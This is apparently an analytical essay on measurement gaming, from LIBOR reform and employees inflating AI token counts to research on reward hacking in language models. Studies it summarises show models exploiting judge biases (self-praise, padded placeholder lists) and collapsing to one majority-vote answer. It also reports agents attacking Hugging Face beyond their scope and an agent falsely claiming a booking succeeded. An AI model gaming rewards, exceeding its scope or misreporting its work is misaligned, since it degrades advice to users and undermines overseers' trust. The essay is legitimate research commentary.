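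The requirement applies to the market as a whole, not to each day's figure. The suggested order of evidence is completed transactions, then firm offers to buy or sell, then expert judgement. On a quiet day, a benchmark could be based entirely on offers or on extrapolation from earlier deals. In the accompanying press release, IOSCO (2013) confirmed that individual figures need not be based "solely or even predominantly" on transactions. However, a benchmark's administrator must explain how far each figure relied on judgement.

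This flexibility is reasonable, since contracts worth trillions need a rate even when nobody is borrowing. But the principles let the administrator decide whether a market is "active", and the administrator has an interest in keeping the benchmark going. Most IOSCO members did not regulate benchmark administrators at the time, so the principles were recommendations, backed by a request that administrators disclose each year how far they complied. IOSCO's principles make an anchor possible but don't guarantee one, because they don't require a correction when judgement and later transactions differ.

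### Two rates in place of one

Duffie and Stein proposed splitting LIBOR's role between two benchmarks. The first, called LIBOR+, would still measure what banks pay to borrow, but would use actual borrowing from all large investors. In the prototype, a bank that borrowed today counts in full. For a bank that didn't, the algorithm uses its most recent transaction, and older transactions get less weight. Suppose the weight halves each day. If one bank borrowed today at 4.00 per cent and another last borrowed two days ago at 4.20 per cent, the second counts a quarter as much as the first, and the rate is 4.04 per cent.

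The prototype followed LIBOR reasonably closely for one-month and three-month loans, though it varied more from day to day. The match was considerably worse for six-month loans, partly because there were fewer of them. In addition, when markets are under stress, only the safest banks find it worthwhile to borrow for six months, so the average rate on actual transactions comes out too low. Transactions are real outcomes, but those that happen may not represent those that would have happened if riskier banks had also borrowed.

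The second benchmark would be a nearly risk-free rate from a large and busy market. Most people who traded LIBOR derivatives wanted to hedge or bet on interest rates in general and didn't particularly care about the riskiness of banks. They used LIBOR because everyone else did, which made its contracts easy to buy and sell.

One candidate was the interest rate on US Treasury bills, the government's short-term debt. Market participants were unenthusiastic because investors rush to buy these bills in a crisis, which pushes their rates below other safe rates. Duffie and Stein think people exaggerate this concern, and point out that three-month Treasury bill rates had a correlation of 0.995 with another nearly risk-free rate between 2001 and 2013. That correlation is weak reassurance, because interest rates rose and fell by several percentage points over those years, and two rates could correlate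 almost perfectly and still separate for a few weeks during a crisis.

### Can traders manipulate real transactions?

One objection is that a thin market makes a poor foundation for a benchmark even if every number in it is real. A few unusual loans can swing the average, and a trader can arrange such loans on purpose. Duffie and Stein accept this, which is why they didn't want LIBOR+ to be the main benchmark for derivatives.

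Suppose a rate is the average of 25 loans of $40 million each, $1 billion in all, and a bank with a $10 billion derivatives position wants the rate to rise. The bank borrows another $40 million at half a percentage point above the average, which raises the average by about 0.019 points. Over three months, the extra interest costs the bank $50,000 and the higher rate earns it about $480,000. Having to take out a real loan is some deterrent, since lying to a panel was free, but the scheme is still profitable.

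In a market a thousand times as large, the same shift would require $40 billion of overpriced loans and cost $50 million, while the gain would still be about $480,000. The shift would lose money because the market is larger relative to the bets on it, even though the rules about honesty are the same.

Better calculation methods also help. An administrator can average over a longer period, include more kinds of transaction, or give less weight to small trades, which are the easiest to distort. Each method has a drawback; a broader average, for example, is harder to manipulate but matches less closely what any particular user wants to measure. Basing the rate on transactions is therefore not enough on its own, and the objection holds against a version of LIBOR+ that the whole derivatives market depends on. It is much weaker against a rate from a market where moving the price costs more than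 it earns.

The United States largely took that second route. In 2017 a committee convened by the Federal Reserve chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which is calculated from overnight loans backed by Treasury securities, a market where hundreds of billions of dollars are lent each day. Banks stopped submitting estimates for dollar LIBOR at the end of June 2023.

The new rate is much better anchored than LIBOR, partly because it measures something different. LIBOR included the risk that a bank might fail, and some lenders wanted a rate that did. During the financial crisis, LIBOR rose by several percentage points while Treasury rates fell, so a bank whose loans followed a risk-free rate would have earned less just as its own borrowing became more expensive. Seismologists also got a sounder measure partly by changing what they measured, when they replaced intensity with seismic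 moment.

### Climbing the token leaderboard

In 2026 several technology companies were measuring their employees' AI use in tokens, each roughly a word. That April, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) described "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard that a Meta employee had built independently to rank more than 85,000 colleagues by token use. The Information, a technology news site, had first reported it.

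Amazon had set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, and had begun to show token use on internal leaderboards. It had also released MeshClaw, a tool that lets employees create AI agents to sort email or start software deployments. Some employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were giving these agents unnecessary work to raise their token counts. The newspaper first reported this on 12 May in *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, and Fortune (2026) summarised the article the same day.

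Amazon had told staff that it would not use the figures in performance evaluations, but several didn't believe it. One said, "Managers are looking at it." The company later ended the public contest by restricting the team-wide statistics so that only employees and their managers could see them, but staff had worried most about managers seeing them.

People can inflate a count to avoid having a low one, even if they don't care about having the highest. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software developers, that they wanted to avoid looking like they used too little AI. The engineer asked an AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, although this was ten times slower, and had it build prototypes of features that nobody intended to develop.

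In the multitask model, exam practice tires the teacher, which limits how much of it she does. But running an agent in the background takes the employee almost no effort, and the employer pays for the tokens. Token use may well have indicated who was finding the tools useful before anyone ranked employees by it. Once people could raise it at will, a high count could mean a productive engineer, a worried one or an agent doing nothing useful.

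The evidence is thin, since it comes mostly from a handful of anonymous employees and none of these reports shows what share of the tokens was wasted or whether anyone's work suffered. Some pressure may also have served the companies' purpose, if it led reluctant developers to try tools that helped them. A weekly-use target suits that purpose better than a leaderboard, because a developer meets it by using AI once a week and gains nothing by using more.

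Amazon changed its guidance that autumn. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, Amazon warned in engineering guidelines published on 27 October that using more tokens is not the same as delivering more value, though it still expected AI to be at the centre of software engineering. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) adds that Amazon wants engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers and business results. These effects are closer to the purpose of using AI, but they take longer to appear, and it is hard to tell how much of a product's success came from one engineer's use of AI.

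## Training language models on judges' scores

Amazon's developers inflated their token counts because they knew someone was counting. A language model can inflate its score without knowing it is being scored, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the score came from a reward model trained on comparisons. Many AI developers now use a judge model instead, a general-purpose language model that grades another model's answers, often against a rubric.

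### From a rubric to an update

Some tasks don't need a judge. If a maths problem has a known solution, or a program comes with tests, a short script can check the answer and score it 1 or 0. Developers call this a verifiable reward. Medical advice has no similar check, because an answer can be accurate but incomplete or far too long. For tasks like this, developers attach a rubric to each question.

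*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric from its medical training data. The rubric is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence could answer the question, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Some concern facts, such as the peak between ages two and three, while others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

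The judge model reads the question, the answer and the rubric, and gives a yes or no for each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as

score = (weight of good features present + weight of bad features absent) / total weight

Here is a shortened version of the elbow rubric, with made-up weights and a made-up penalty:

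| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the usual range, 1 to 4 years | 5 | yes | yes |
| Says the injury is rare after 5 | 3 | no | yes |
| Mentions loose ligaments | 2 | yes | yes |
| Makes a false medical claim | −2 | no | yes |
| **Score** | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

B wins despite its false claim, because whoever set the weights made an extra fact worth more than avoiding an error.

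The training algorithm then has to turn scores into changes in the model's parameters. The training experiments described here all used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, 16 in both of these studies, and the algorithm calculates for each one

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

It adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, then moves on to new questions.

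### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the judge's score as

score = quality + bias + noise

M = V + error applies here too, and the error has two parts. Noise varies at random from answer to answer, so its effect on the model averages out over thousands of updates. Bias is a consistent preference for something other than quality, such as length or flattery, so it keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

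Suppose a model writes 16 equally good answers, four of which praise themselves as thorough and accurate, and the judge adds 0.5 points for self-praise. If the scores contain no noise, those four answers each have an advantage of +1.73 and the other twelve each have −0.58. Training then makes self-praise more common without improving quality. A bonus of only 0.05 would produce the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. Even a slight bias can therefore steer training once the answers hardly differ in quality.

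A larger bias can also make quality fall. With a 0.5 bonus for self-praise, a self-praising answer of quality 0.4 scores 0.9 and beats a plain answer of quality 0.8. Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking when the average bias rises during training while average quality stays flat or falls.

With an ordinary judge, nobody can observe quality directly, and the many biases are hard to separate. Wang and colleagues therefore added biases of their own. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. One copy of a larger model scored each answer against the rubric. A second copy added 0.5 if the answer contained a particular feature, which was a specific word, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The researchers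 recorded the two parts of the score separately, so they could see which one was rising.

The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature. Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the step when the bonus had clearly widened the gap between the two scores and the feature was common among high-scoring answers.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Hacking begins at step | Odds ratio early in training |
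|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. Features associated with good answers became widespread sooner, probably because training for quality was already increasing their use. Six runs is a small sample for this conclusion, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

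Once hacking had begun, it spread quickly in every run except the format run. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the format in 66 per cent of attempts and the others in at least 95 per cent. A feature that is harder for the model to produce takes longer to spread, even if the reward is the same.

The damage depended on which bias was planted. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4. Training with the bonus for specific words raised it only to 44.4, and training with the bonus for self-praise left it at 36.1, which is 6.7 points below the untrained model.

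### Training with ordinary judges

Experiments with planted biases show what a bias can do, but not how much a model can exploit an ordinary judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used unmodified judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions, and separately on about 19,800 science questions. In each field, the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. To check the results, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers against the same rubrics. The researchers did not use the panel's scores in training.

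Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. With the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not trend upwards. Under GPT-4o-mini, the share rose in the same way for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the 7-billion-parameter model, so using a bigger model did not solve the problem.

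Even training with the weak judge improved the model somewhat. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 before slipping to 0.36. The model's score on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Training with the strong judge reached 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues say the weak-judge run lost a quarter of its gain, but by their own figures it lost about a fifth.

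They also collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge marked a criterion as met and every member of the panel disagreed with it. In 36 per cent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the judge read something into the answer that it didn't contain, and in 29 per cent it accepted a claim that was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both models.

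Yang, Guo and colleagues found a steeper decline. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from outside the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a stronger model and costs about 20 times as much. On medical questions, the two scores rose together until about step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31.2 per cent. The training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent, while the reference score averaged 28.2 per cent over steps 400 to 600. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with reward models. On science questions, the reference score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent. By then the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran until it hit the length limit.

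### What a panel of models can show

A reference judge that is always five points too harsh lowers the whole curve but can't make it turn downwards. If the reference score falls while the training score rises, the two judges must respond differently to something that changed during training. The fall doesn't prove which judge is right, because a reference judge that penalized lists too heavily would also produce a falling curve as the lists grew longer. Yang, Guo and colleagues concede this, and rely partly on the answers themselves, where the placeholder lists are easy to see.

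Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with human experts, using about 3,200 verdicts in medicine and a similar number in science. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The three panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, about the level of agreement among human experts on similar tasks. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

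But GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it was as close to the experts as the panel checking it. The panel rejected 15 to 28 per cent of the credits this judge had newly given, but some of those rejections may have been mistaken. The results for GPT-4o-mini are more convincing because it was measurably worse and the panel rejected a growing share of its new credits.

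The panel's three models also agreed with each other on 95 to 97 per cent of criteria. This would be reassuring if they made unrelated mistakes, as Pouillet's gas, liquid and metal thermometers probably did. But language models from different companies may have more in common than those thermometers, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out that the panel and the training judges share some faults.

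Wang and colleagues may have found an example when they tested their models on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers. The model that had learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the one trained without a planted bias, even though it was much worse at following instructions on a separate test (23.7 against 33.3). Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge happened to favor the same habits.

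A panel using the training rubric also can't detect what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with those of the untrained model. With the rubric in hand, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4 per cent. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model had lost ground:

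| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent to avoiding errors or unwanted material. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's social media feed, where tuning came at the expense of whatever the score omitted. Mahmoud and colleagues stress, however, that their evidence is a correlation.

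The judgement without a rubric also relied on a convention. The researchers told the panel to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That instruction is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer the training had produced. On HealthBench questions, the same model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The researchers didn't ask patients or doctors, who might have given yet another figure for the loss.

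### Dropping criteria at random

A rubric that never changes gives the model a fixed target. Yang, Guo and colleagues tried removing a random part of each rubric at every training step, a method they call rubric dropout. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

Dropout doesn't change what pays on average. If the algorithm drops each criterion with probability f, an answer's average lead over its group, measured in weighted points before the division by the standard deviation, shrinks to (1 − f) times its old size. The lead also becomes noisier, with

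variance = f(1 − f) × (sum of the squared leads on each criterion)

Suppose two answers each lead by six points. One gets all six from a single criterion, and the other gets one point from each of six criteria. The squared leads sum to 36 for the first and 6 for the second, so the first answer's lead has six times the variance. In theory, this slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows general improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues call this a motivating intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

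Those results are reference scores in per cent, averaged over steps 400 to 600, except for the peak:

| Field and model size | Peak without dropout | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Medical, 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
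| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout helped in almost every case, by up to seven points, but it only slowed the decline. The largest science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak with 50 per cent dropout, compared with 21.5 without. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria, which the researchers tried only on the largest medical model, did slightly worse than dropping none.

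The gains are also uncertain, because nearly every figure comes from one training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which the researchers trained twice with 50 per cent dropout. One run averaged 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other averaged 23.1. The single run without dropout averaged 23.2. Since two runs of the same method differed by about three points, the medical results are weak evidence, though the larger gains in science are harder to dismiss.

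In every row, stopping at the peak would have beaten continuing with dropout. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of stopping, since the peak is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, but in science the difference is at least ten points. To stop at the right time, a developer needs some signal other than the training score, which generally keeps rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the same model would be to write those answers without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. However, the signal was checked only against the panel, and it would miss anything the rubric misses.

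Wang and colleagues had a language model agent search the training logs for signs of hacking. The agent had no access to the planted bonus, and across six runs its best version estimated the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average. Each run contained a single planted bias, which is easier to find than the mixture of biases in an ordinary judge.

Rubrics contain overlapping criteria, which makes dropout less effective. The elbow rubric has three criteria about the injury becoming rare in older children. If each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three disappear in only one step out of eight, and in the other seven at least one keeps rewarding the same sentence. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes them in half the steps. Yang, Guo and colleagues report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points from this refinement. The 2.8-point gain comes from the model they trained twice, and in the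 other pair of runs the refinement did 1.1 points worse.

### Repairing rubrics and fitting judges

Dropout leaves the faults in the rubric. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to remove them before training starts. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, the answer might correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

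The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, and counted how often a rubric gave the better one a higher score. The repaired rubrics did so for 77.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 74.0 for the best rival method and 70.1 for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answer in full. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria.

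The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 questions. Repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. Qwen3-4B's length-corrected win rate on one benchmark was 42.4 per cent, compared with 42.2 for the best rival and 40.0 before training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call their evidence of less reward hacking indirect, because GPT-4.1 judged these results and the researchers did not track a reference score during training to see whether it peaked and fell. The method can repair only the defects that its own models recognise.

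The third remedy is the first to use real outcomes. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents at a simulated customer-service desk, where a program can check whether the right booking or refund is in the database. They had a judge model assess 85 records of the agents' work. Where its verdicts disagreed with the database, a language model rewrote the judge's rubric. They then stopped changing the rubric and tested it on 62 new records, in 52 of which the agent had failed.

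The judge passed nine of the failures with a generic rubric and six with the fitted rubric. That is a third fewer, though the paper describes it as about half as many. In one of the three additional failures caught with the fitted rubric, the booking system returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The fitted rubric directed the judge to the error message, whereas the judge could accept the agent's claim under the generic rubric.

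The two judges disagreed only on those three records, and the result could be chance, since three coin tosses come out all the same one time in four. Both judges also failed eight of the ten successful agents, so a rule that failed every agent would have been right more often than either judge. In a second test, on simulated shopping, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. Quinn and colleagues report that the difference in overall agreement isn't statistically significant.

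The principle is still stronger than the numerical results, because their rubric was corrected against outcomes that no judge model had produced. Neither of the other remedies does this. But the comparison with outcomes stops once the rubric is final. If a developer then trained an agent on the judge's verdicts, the agent could find weaknesses that the original 85 records never revealed, and only fresh outcomes would expose them.

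### Checks with a definite answer

Training only on tasks with verifiable rewards still relies on human judgment, because a person has to decide what to test. This approach may seem safer than using judges because a test suite gives the same result every time and flattery doesn't affect its results.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4 per cent, or about 82 problems. That rate can't be applied to the other 362, because models did better on those, but even if they all had sound tests, about 16 per cent of the benchmark would be faulty.

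The flawed tests rejected correct solutions. Suppose a problem asks for a function that sorts dates, and the hidden test looks for one called sort_dates. A correct program that names the function order_dates scores 0. A benchmark with such tests understates a model's ability. Training on them would teach the model to guess names, and the log would record each lucky guess as an improvement in programming.

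Verifiable rewards still have an advantage over judges, because their errors are easier to find when someone checks for them. An engineer can read a test, run it on a solution known to work and correct it, but nobody can determine a judge model's preferences by reading its parameters.

### Simpler metrics and narrower tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu sees such errors as part of a larger problem. In Social Europe in October 2026, he argued that AI companies are producing "distorted intelligence" by relentlessly training models on imperfect measures, including user approval, engagement and benchmark scores. He blames this for the models' cheating, overconfidence and sycophancy. He also suspects that the harm spreads, because companies tune one general model for coding, then legal work, then mathematics, and each round may disrupt abilities it acquired earlier.

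Acemoglu's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI agents pursuing a goal in a test. One agent acknowledged in its log that the attack was outside its intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." The log is consistent with his account, but it doesn't show which part of the training caused the behaviour. He presents the spread of harm as a suspicion and says nobody can know for sure.

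Wang and colleagues' results give it some support. Their model learned to praise itself while training on health questions, and its score on a separate writing benchmark fell from 4.5 to 3.3. Training on the same questions without the planted bias lowered the score only to 4.1. A fault in one field's score therefore hurt performance in another, though this was one small model, far from the systems Acemoglu has in mind.

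He proposes simpler metrics, which should be harder to game, and models that each do one clearly defined job. Simpler criteria would give a judge less to overlook. Over a third of the false credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' study came from criteria with several parts, which could be split into single requirements, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues require of their repaired rubrics. But a simple total score can still be easy to game, as Amazon's staff could inflate a count of tokens with almost no effort. Making a score simpler also usually means leaving things out, and in the medical experiment the qualities that suffered were mostly the ones that the rubrics barely covered.

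Restricting each model to its own field would limit how far the harm can spread, since a decline in writing matters little if a model only answers health questions. But it would not have helped the patients, because both models got worse in their own fields. The self-praising model became worse at health questions, the one subject it was training on, and Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model became less accurate about medicine.

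The better argument for narrow tasks is that their outcomes are easier to record. A program can check whether a refund reached the right account, but no comparable check exists for whether a model is a good general assistant. A company that limited a model to handling refunds but never checked them would gain little from the restriction. None of these experiments compared a specialised model with a general one trained on the same scores, so Acemoglu's proposal, as he states it, remains untested.

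## When agreement itself is rewarded

With a consensus reward, the model answers the same question several times, and the training program counts the most common answer as correct. This doesn't require a known answer or a working test, as a verifiable reward does, or a rubric, as a judge model usually does. Developers like this method because questions without known answers are easy to collect, and the most common of many answers is usually right more often than a single answer.

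### From a vote to an update

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. At each step, a program picks 16 maths questions and has the model write 32 answers to each. It finds the most common final answer to each question, gives 1 point to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest, and updates the model's parameters once. The updated model's answers then determine which answers earn points at the next step.

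Suppose the right answer to a question is 15. The model answers 12 half the time, 15 in 40 per cent of attempts and something else in the other 10 per cent. In ten typical attempts, the five 12s win the vote and score 1. The group average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so by the GRPO formula each 12 has an advantage of +1 and every other answer has −1, including the four correct ones. If each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer, the shares change like this:

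| Round | 12 (wrong) | 15 (right) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

If the model had started with 15 at 50 per cent and 12 at 40 per cent, its accuracy would, by the same arithmetic, have risen from 50 to 97 per cent. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.97 either way, so nobody could tell from the training log whether the model was learning the right answer or the wrong one.

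With few attempts, the less common answer can win the vote by chance. The answer 15 has a lower share than 12, but it would still beat 12 about 30% of the time with 16 attempts and about 4% of the time with 256.

### Early gains, then the same answer to everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. Accuracy roughly doubled at its peak with each set. On two of them, training by voting did about as well as training on the true answers. On DAPO, the largest set, with about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, then fell sharply. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the other sets when training continued past two full passes through the problems.

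Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, also found early gains, this time in a general-purpose model. On a test of 500 maths problems, voting raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score from 63.6 to 67.8 per cent, and GRPO with true answers raised it to 67.4. But they warned that a model could exploit the vote by answering 0 to every maths problem.

Something close to that happened in the DAPO run. As accuracy fell, the share of matching answers suddenly jumped. The model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal, because identical answers always win the vote. Always answering correctly would earn the same reward but is much harder to learn.

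In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's own attempts. Performance improved at first but collapsed at around step 500, and the model settled on 0 as its fixed answer. The paper prints two responses from step 846 in which the model's working was right but its final answer was 0. One question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, and the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams. The other asked for the top speed of a wheel turning against friction, and the model derived the right formula. Both responses received full reward because all the other attempts also ended in 0.

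Rahman and colleagues say the model gave this answer regardless of the problem, but don't report a count across all the questions. The two examples show that the model could still do at least some of the science. Checking the working might have caught the problem, but the reward depended only on the final answer.

### What the collapse theorem proves

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a general version of the table above. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer to one particular question. If a round of training goes as far as the algorithm allows, the new value is

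new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model, and the table uses e^(1/β) = 2. By the theorem, p converges to 1, and the probability left for all other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) each round, which is one half in the table. The model ends up always giving whichever answer had the majority at the start.

The proof assumes that the same answer wins every vote, which requires a large enough sample, and that every update raises that answer's share. The updates also mustn't shrink too quickly, because the share could then keep rising but level off at, say, 80 per cent. Real updates make only part of the change the theorem assumes, so convergence would be slower than the theorem's rate.

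The theorem explains why a model becomes more certain, but not why it gets worse. Suppose the majority answer is right on 60 questions out of 100, and a single attempt is right 45 per cent of the time. If each question followed the theorem separately, accuracy would rise to 60 per cent and stay there. But the theorem assumes that the majority answer to each question stays the same, which is no longer true when a model switches to answering 0.

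Models can also do better than the theorem allows. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training by vote raised the accuracy of a model's majority answers from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. Even its single attempts became more accurate than its original majority answers. Both results are possible because the model uses the same parameters to answer every question, so training on one question changes its answers to others.

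In a small experiment, He and colleagues saw this when they rewarded the model's own confidence instead of a vote. They trained a model on 25 questions, one at a time. On 22 of them, it became more certain of its original answer, whether right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. They then trained it separately on each of six questions where the most rewarded attempt was mostly wrong, and each time the model learned to answer two unseen questions correctly. But these were the same two questions whose answers had changed from wrong to right in the first test, so they may have been unusually easy to fix.

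In longer runs, He and colleagues tried five rewards based on a model's own outputs, with many training settings. Nearly all of them eventually made the model worse. Their most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the DAPO problems.

### Why wrong votes can still teach

Wilson and colleagues explain why training can improve a model even when many of the votes are wrong. The attempts at each question and their rewards determine a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters. The algorithm adds up the gradients from a batch of questions before each update. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to it. A single wrong vote therefore has little effect, even on its own question, and wrong votes do serious harm only if they push the parameters in the same direction.

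Suppose each of 100 questions contributes one unit of change in a useful direction. The vote is wrong on 25 of them, and each wrong vote adds an error four units long. If the errors are all at right angles to each other, their combined length is 4 × √25 = 20, against a useful total of 100. If they all point the same way, it is 4 × 25 = 100, as large as the useful total. With 10,000 questions and the same share of wrong votes, errors at right angles would equal only 2 per cent of the useful total, but errors in the same direction would still match it.

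Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they used the same attempts to calculate one update from majority votes and another from true answers. They compared the directions of the two updates on a scale where 1 means identical and −1 means opposite. After they corrected for the limited number of questions, the estimates were between 0.997 and 1.013, where values above 1 are due to sampling error.

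They also corrupted the true rewards for one of the models. In one version they flipped rewards at random, and in another they marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct.

| Reward | Share of rewards that were wrong | Match with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
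| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Errors that followed a rule were badly misleading, while the same number of random errors was harmless. This is like the distinction between noise and bias in a judge model's scores, except that here it applies across questions.

The effect also extended to questions where the majority answer was wrong. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base had 76 such questions, and Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update made the right answer more likely on 82 per cent of them. They also followed 66 hard test problems on which the model's majority answer was initially wrong. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation in the sampling would explain.

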